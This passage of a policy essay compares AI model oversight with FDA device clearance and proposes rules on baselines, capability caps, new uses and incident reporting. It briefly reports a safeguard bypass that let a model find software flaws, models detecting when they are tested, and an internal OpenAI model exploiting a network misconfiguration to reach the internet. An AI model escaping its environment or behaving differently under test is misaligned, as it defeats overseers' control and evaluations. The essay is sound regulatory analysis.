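This review doesn't use equivalence. It covers any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, however similar the model is to an older one. But outsiders can't judge whether the level is sensible, because the tests are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch mistakes.

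The government completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds because their release can't be undone.

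The government had intervened more forcefully before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for everyone, days after their launch. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the company traced the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them.

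The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, but in practice the government treated the two models differently. Fortune (2026) reported that the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 after two weeks. When Fable 5 returned to the public, Mythos 5 was still available only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol that month at the administration's request.

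Officials were responding to a specific weakness, and there is no sign that they asked whether Fable 5 was safer or more dangerous than the model before it. That let them act quickly, but without a published standard it is hard to tell what Anthropic had to fix. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Under the EU Code, Fable 5 might have lost its status as a safe reference model after a discovery like Amazon's, but Anthropic would then have had six months to deal with any other models that depended on it.

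The executive order contains no separate rule for updates to a model the government has already reviewed. Coverage depends on ability, so an update that still reaches the threshold should count as a covered model again. But in September, people familiar with the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear how to define a covered model, and that the government was in effect trusting companies to know when they had made a new one. If updates don't count, a company could avoid review by releasing a large improvement as an update. But a company that updates its model every month could have a version under review almost all the time if every update counts.

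## How far does the device lesson carry over to AI, and what rules would follow?

A new surgical clamp can get 510(k) clearance if it does the same job as an older one just as safely. AI developers usually sell a new model as more capable, so a claim of equivalence can only be about risk. That claim is harder to support because the same ability often creates both the benefit and the danger. A model that helps a bank's engineers find more flaws in their software could also help a thief find them.

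### Where the lesson is stronger for AI

General-purpose AI models have no counterpart to a device's intended use. The da Vinci's broadest label covered only surgery, whereas one customer may use an AI model to write a birthday poem and another to run a company's servers. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the full range of uses is unknown, and that developers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific, testable claims.

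AI models also change much faster. Intuitive released four generations of the da Vinci between 2000 and 2014, while a developer that releases a model every two months releases four in six months. Even with surgical mesh, which changed more slowly than AI models do, some serious faults were discovered only after the next generation was on sale. Millions of people may use an AI model in its first week, so obvious faults should appear sooner. But a subtle security flaw that a model leaves in its customers' software could go unnoticed for years.

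Researchers also have fewer agreed ways to measure harm from AI. In a cancer trial, they can count how many patients are alive and how many have relapsed. AI Now explains that the FDA and drug makers agree on such an "end point" before a trial, and sometimes accept a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, for an outcome that takes longer to observe. Most safety tests of AI models rely on surrogates, such as using a score on hacking questions to estimate the damage real attackers would do with the model's help. The cervical cancer trial showed how badly early results can mislead, and some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

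### Where the lesson is weaker

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. By contrast, Intuitive's recall to inspect arms on 100 robots took five years. Being able to withdraw a model quickly makes it less dangerous to release it on little evidence, provided that someone notices the problem. But a developer can't take back a model whose weights people have downloaded, or undo a cyberattack that has already happened. Central control also lets a bad update reach every user on the same day, whereas a new surgical robot spreads from hospital to hospital over years.

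The new model may also be the safer one. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions. If that result holds in ordinary use, a rule that delayed Astra for a year would have kept customers on the less safe model. Defenders of 510(k) make the same argument about improved hinges and coatings. The argument is weaker for a model with new abilities, which may break rules less often but do far more damage when it does.

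The biggest difference is that no regulator in the United States clears AI models for general release. Some of the confusion about robotic cancer surgery came from what people read into FDA clearance. AI developers have no such finding to cite, but there is also no regulator to reject a weak comparison, as the FDA can. The statistical problems with equivalence therefore apply to AI almost unchanged, while the lessons about how the FDA ran its process matter mainly if governments set up a similar regulator.

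### Would an FDA for AI help?

People have proposed such a regulator for about a decade. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) argued for a federal agency that could require approval before a company deployed certain algorithms. The agency would leave most algorithms alone and concentrate on the most opaque and dangerous. Tutt drew on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous antifreeze chemical without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a law the next year requiring review of new drugs before sale. Tutt wanted lawmakers to act on algorithms before a similar disaster.

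The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looked at medical devices as well as drugs. It proposed that regulators approve the most capable general-purpose models before release, with a second approval for high-risk applications built on them. It discussed the equivalence route briefly, warning under the heading "false similarity risks" that successive predicates can drift away from the use the FDA first approved and no longer be suitable comparisons. The institute instead modelled its proposal on the FDA's strictest class of devices.

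AI Now's report found that FDA-style approval is poorly suited to general-purpose models and best suited to the finished applications built on them, because testers can check whether an application works for a stated purpose. The report concentrates on drugs and refers readers to the Ada Lovelace Institute for devices. It doesn't say whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would allow release only if the results met every requirement. This scheme is further from 510(k) than any of the others, because the developer would have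 to show that each model was safe in its own right.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required for releasing models in the United States. The White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan.

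*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval of AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton compared AI with a new drug and said the work needed to convince the FDA costs about a billion dollars (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

#### Cost, capture and weak tests

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts a multi-stage clinical trial at tens of millions of dollars, far below Hinton's figure for the whole process. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that training a single leading model would cost a billion dollars by 2027. At that price, $30 million of safety testing would add 3%, which a large developer could easily afford, but the same expense might put a small company out of business. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for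 smaller companies with fewer users, but a model with few users could still help someone build a weapon. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, object to licensing more generally and call it a recipe for "technological stagnation".

Critics also worry that companies would gain too much influence over a regulator they fund, a problem known as capture. Company fees provide about half of the FDA's budget. The agency has also taken advice from outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as the consultancy McKinsey, which advised it on opioid policy while opioid makers were paying the firm to help sell their drugs. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded AI body with the credit-rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the issuers they rated. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to write the safety standards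 and having companies pay for shared testing tools.

The objection about test science is harder to answer with money. There is "no settled science of frontier assessment", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with light requirements and exploratory evidence, then tightening the rules as the regulator learns. That is sensible, but the regulator would approve the first models on weak evidence. If developers could then use those models as baselines, they would play the same role in AI that devices from before 1976 play in medical device clearance.

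A regulator would be under strong pressure to allow such comparisons because it could not repeat a full review for every monthly update, just as the FDA could not put every new clamp through premarket approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself credits "similarity exemptions" with helping the FDA balance innovation and risk. So even a strict approval law would probably need rules for when a comparison is good enough. The five rules below could also go into a voluntary code or a developer's own safety framework.

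### Compare with a fixed baseline as well as the last model

In the worked example of predicate creep, a second comparison, with the original device, would have revealed the decline. Joint registries made a similar comparison for the ASR XL hip. When a manufacturer updates an AI device under a change control plan, the FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the version just before the update.

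Tutt gives an example of a fixed baseline for self-driving cars. With 95% statistical confidence, a car's algorithm would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012. Even if the test cars had no fatal accidents at all, they would need to drive about

(3 ÷ 1.13) × 100 million ≈ 265 million miles.

At the 2012 rate, drivers would have about three fatal accidents over that distance, and the chance of having none would be only 5%. Gathering direct evidence about rare disasters therefore takes a lot of testing, even when everyone agrees on what to count.

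For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to keep an old version running and repeat each test on both the old and new versions. It would be more useful to compare how much harm skilled testers could do with each version while its safeguards were on than to set a fixed limit on hacking skill. A new model will nearly always be better at hacking than one from two years ago, so a fixed limit would block almost every release.

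A developer could satisfy this rule on paper by choosing an old model that behaved unusually badly, or a test so easy that both models get full marks. To prevent this, an outside body should choose the baseline and the tests before anyone sees the new model's results.

### Cap the total change before a full reassessment

No rule set a point at which the FDA had to examine the whole chain of predicates behind a surgical mesh. Anthropic's old policy did set such a point for AI, at a fourfold increase in effective compute.

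A cap could also apply to METR's time horizon. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and a developer releases a model every two months. A fourfold cap would then require a full assessment at the fourth release, after eight months. A twofold cap would require one at every second release. The stricter cap would catch problems earlier, but it might make the assessments less thorough, as testing every three months did at Anthropic.

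A developer could most easily get around a cap by measuring something that grows slowly. For example, it could count only training computation while improving the product by giving the same model better tools or a longer memory. The cap should therefore apply to the product as customers use it. Even then, it would miss changes in behaviour that come without a gain in ability, such as GPT-4.1's weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Requiring reassessment by a set deadline, regardless of the measured change, would limit how long such a problem could go unexamined.

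### Let baselines expire

A manufacturer can still claim equivalence to a legally marketed device from before 1976. Such a device may be far worse than the best ones now on sale. But a newer device isn't always a better baseline, because its faults have had less time to appear.

An AI baseline should therefore have a minimum age as well as a maximum. A regulator might accept only models that have been in public use for at least six months and had a full assessment within the past two years. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones would depend on how quickly faults are found. If a baseline has a serious fault, the regulator should stop accepting it at once and set a deadline for rechecking the models that relied on it, as in the EU Code.

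A rule that baseline models expire can work alongside a fixed baseline if the standard stays the same when the model changes. Suppose the first baseline model helps testers with a dangerous request in 2% of attempts. When that model expires, its replacement must also score 2% or less on the same test. Without this condition, a developer could switch to a more dangerous baseline at each expiry date, and the expiry rule would cause the drift it was meant to prevent.

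The main drawback is that a harmless product might need a new assessment only because a date had passed. This would most burden companies that rarely change their models. A developer could also renew a baseline with little effort by rerunning the original tests a week before the deadline, even if attackers had found new methods since those tests were first run. A renewal should count only if it includes current tests and the faults users have reported.

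### Require direct evidence for new uses

Nobody could have predicted the results of the cervical cancer trial by comparing surgical tasks. AI developers face the same problem when they deploy a model in a new setting. Years of safe conversations are little evidence of what a model will do when it controls a power grid.

Developers' own research is another such setting. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) discusses proposals to make developers wait until a model has been in public use for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts this would help, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. This good objection supports testing the model in the setting where developers will use it. Lorica finds it more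 practical to require an evaluation of internal models before developers use them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria.

Regulators would first need to know about the new use. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then know where to ask for evidence, though the disclosure itself would not show that the use was safe.

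Nobody could run a separate study for every use of a general-purpose model, and a model would be replaced before a trial as long as LACC ended. The rule should therefore cover only uses where a mistake could do serious harm, and the evidence could come from a limited, supervised trial. Tutt suggests approving an algorithm for one setting at a time. For example, a self-driving system might be approved only for motorways, with legal penalties for using it elsewhere.

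A developer could avoid the rule by describing the original use so broadly that nothing counts as new. "General assistance", for example, would cover both writing poetry and managing a power grid. The developer could also ban a risky use in its terms of service but make little effort to enforce the ban. Officials would therefore have to look at what customers actually do with the model rather than rely on the developer's description of its use.

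### Collect incidents with a count of use

The FDA's accident database has no count of operations, and AI incident reporting is starting with the same gap. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Neither the law nor the code requires developers to also report how often people used the model.

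The invented figures below show why that count matters and why a single total isn't enough. "Agent tasks" are jobs in which the model acts by itself, such as changing files or sending emails.

| | January: incidents / uses | January: rate per million | June: incidents / uses | June: rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 / 2 million | 5.0 | 27 / 3 million | 9.0 |
| Conversations | 2 / 38 million | 0.05 | 3 / 197 million | 0.02 |
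| All uses | 12 / 40 million | 0.30 | 30 / 200 million | 0.15 |

The number of incidents has more than doubled, but the overall rate has halved because the number of harmless conversations has grown so much. Agent tasks have become nearly twice as risky, and the overall rate hides this. A developer that reported only the bottom row would satisfy a rule requiring a count of use while concealing the increased risk of agent tasks.

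Aviation has long had a good measure of use, the distance passengers fly. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the risk of dying on a flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while that distance grew by 5% a year. It attributes part of the drop to incident monitoring, though aircraft and training may also have improved. AI has no obvious equivalent measure, since one agent task might last a minute and another a week. Counting hours of agent work might be fairer than counting tasks.

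How the rules define an incident matters as much as how many incidents are counted. Lorica describes how one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. A loss of control that hurts nobody could therefore go unreported. Device makers must report some malfunctions even when nobody was harmed. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that AI companies report near misses, and that businesses using the models also report incidents.

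More reporting has drawbacks. Incident details can help attackers, as Lorica points out, and companies may regard usage figures as trade secrets. They could give both to a regulator in confidence, with only the rates made public. Open-weight models are a harder case, because the developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Companies that host those models could supply partial counts.

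Even a complete count of use would not reveal harms that nobody recognises, such as the security flaw left in a customer's software. For drugs, the FDA collects reports of side effects, and AI Now describes how the agency also searches electronic health records for patterns of harm. An AI regulator could similarly have independent engineers examine a random sample of the code that models write, including code that no customer has complained about.
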